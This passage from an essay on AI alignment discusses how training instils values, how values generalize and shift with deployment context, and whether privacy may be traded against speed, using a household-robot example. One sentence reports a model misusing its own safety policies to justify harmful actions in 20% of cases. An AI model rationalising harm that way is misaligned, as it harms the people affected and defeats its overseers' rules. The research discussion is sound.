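These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. More recent work studies how to make models learn the intended value. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer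 cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese preferences alone fit either value, so the explanations affected which value each copy learned from them.

Li and colleagues also compared models given five rules alone, the same rules with more detailed sub-rules, and the same rules with explanations of the values behind them. With the rules alone, one model misused its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Sub-rules reduced this to 12%, and explanations to 2%. This is evidence for storing the value behind a limit along with the limit.

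It is not clear how widely the method works. A follow-up, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, adapted it to Gemini 3 Flash and found that the traits carried over to new situations, but attributed this to the later training on example chats. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, with a different set of documents, the effects tended to disappear after further training in reasoning.

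Even when training instils the intended value, it can change others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on their choices across 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the models' internal activations was a better predictor (0.45). A designer who trains a language model to be faster or more courteous therefore can't assume that its regard for privacy will stay the same, even if the values sound unrelated.

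The trade-offs also change with the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that telling a model where it is deployed substantially shifts its preferences. The shifts occurred mostly in subjective decisions, such as trading one harm against another, while decisions with a more objective basis stayed stable. The weights a model gives to different values in a test with no stated setting may therefore not apply when it runs a household robot.

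### Values that should not be traded

Some people object to all these ways of finding weights because they think certain values should not be traded at all. On this view, even looking for an exchange rate is a mistake. A host makes this mistake if he works out how many minutes of saved time would justify revealing a guest's illness, even if he concludes that he could not save enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' concern that some values have no common measure also supports this objection.

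The usual reply is that constraints can express this. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends giving each value its own reward instead of combining them into one number, and suggests selecting policies that meet a minimum on each. At the dinner, a privacy minimum of 6 excludes C even if its speed score rises from 10 to 1,000, so the robot never has to decide how much the extra speed is worth. It could also explain that it turned down the guest's offer because the medicine would reveal the diagnosis, instead of saying that the offer wasn't fast enough.

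This reply is partly right, but it depends on what the constraint applies to. In the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning, which Rosen and colleagues describe, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of each cost at or below a fixed bound. Suppose fully disclosing the diagnosis has a cost of 10 and the bound is 1. A plan with a 10% chance of full disclosure meets the constraint, so the robot may risk the user's privacy to save time. Lowering the bound to zero would prevent this, but it would also stop the robot from going to the pharmacy, where somebody might see the label. A rule about conduct, such as "do not tell guests about the diagnosis", avoids both problems because the robot can always obey it.

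Constraints can also conflict with each other. Suppose a guest swallows some of the user's pills by mistake, and another guest, who is a doctor, asks the robot what they were. Answering would reveal the user's diagnosis, but refusing would put the guest's life at risk. Almost everyone would want the robot to answer, so even confidentiality needs at least one exception.

The objection to trading privacy against other values is more convincing if it limits which gains may count against privacy than if it rules out all of them. Saving a life may count, but getting to the pharmacy faster may not. A designer can write this as a limit with an exception for emergencies, so that no amount of saved time counts as an emergency.
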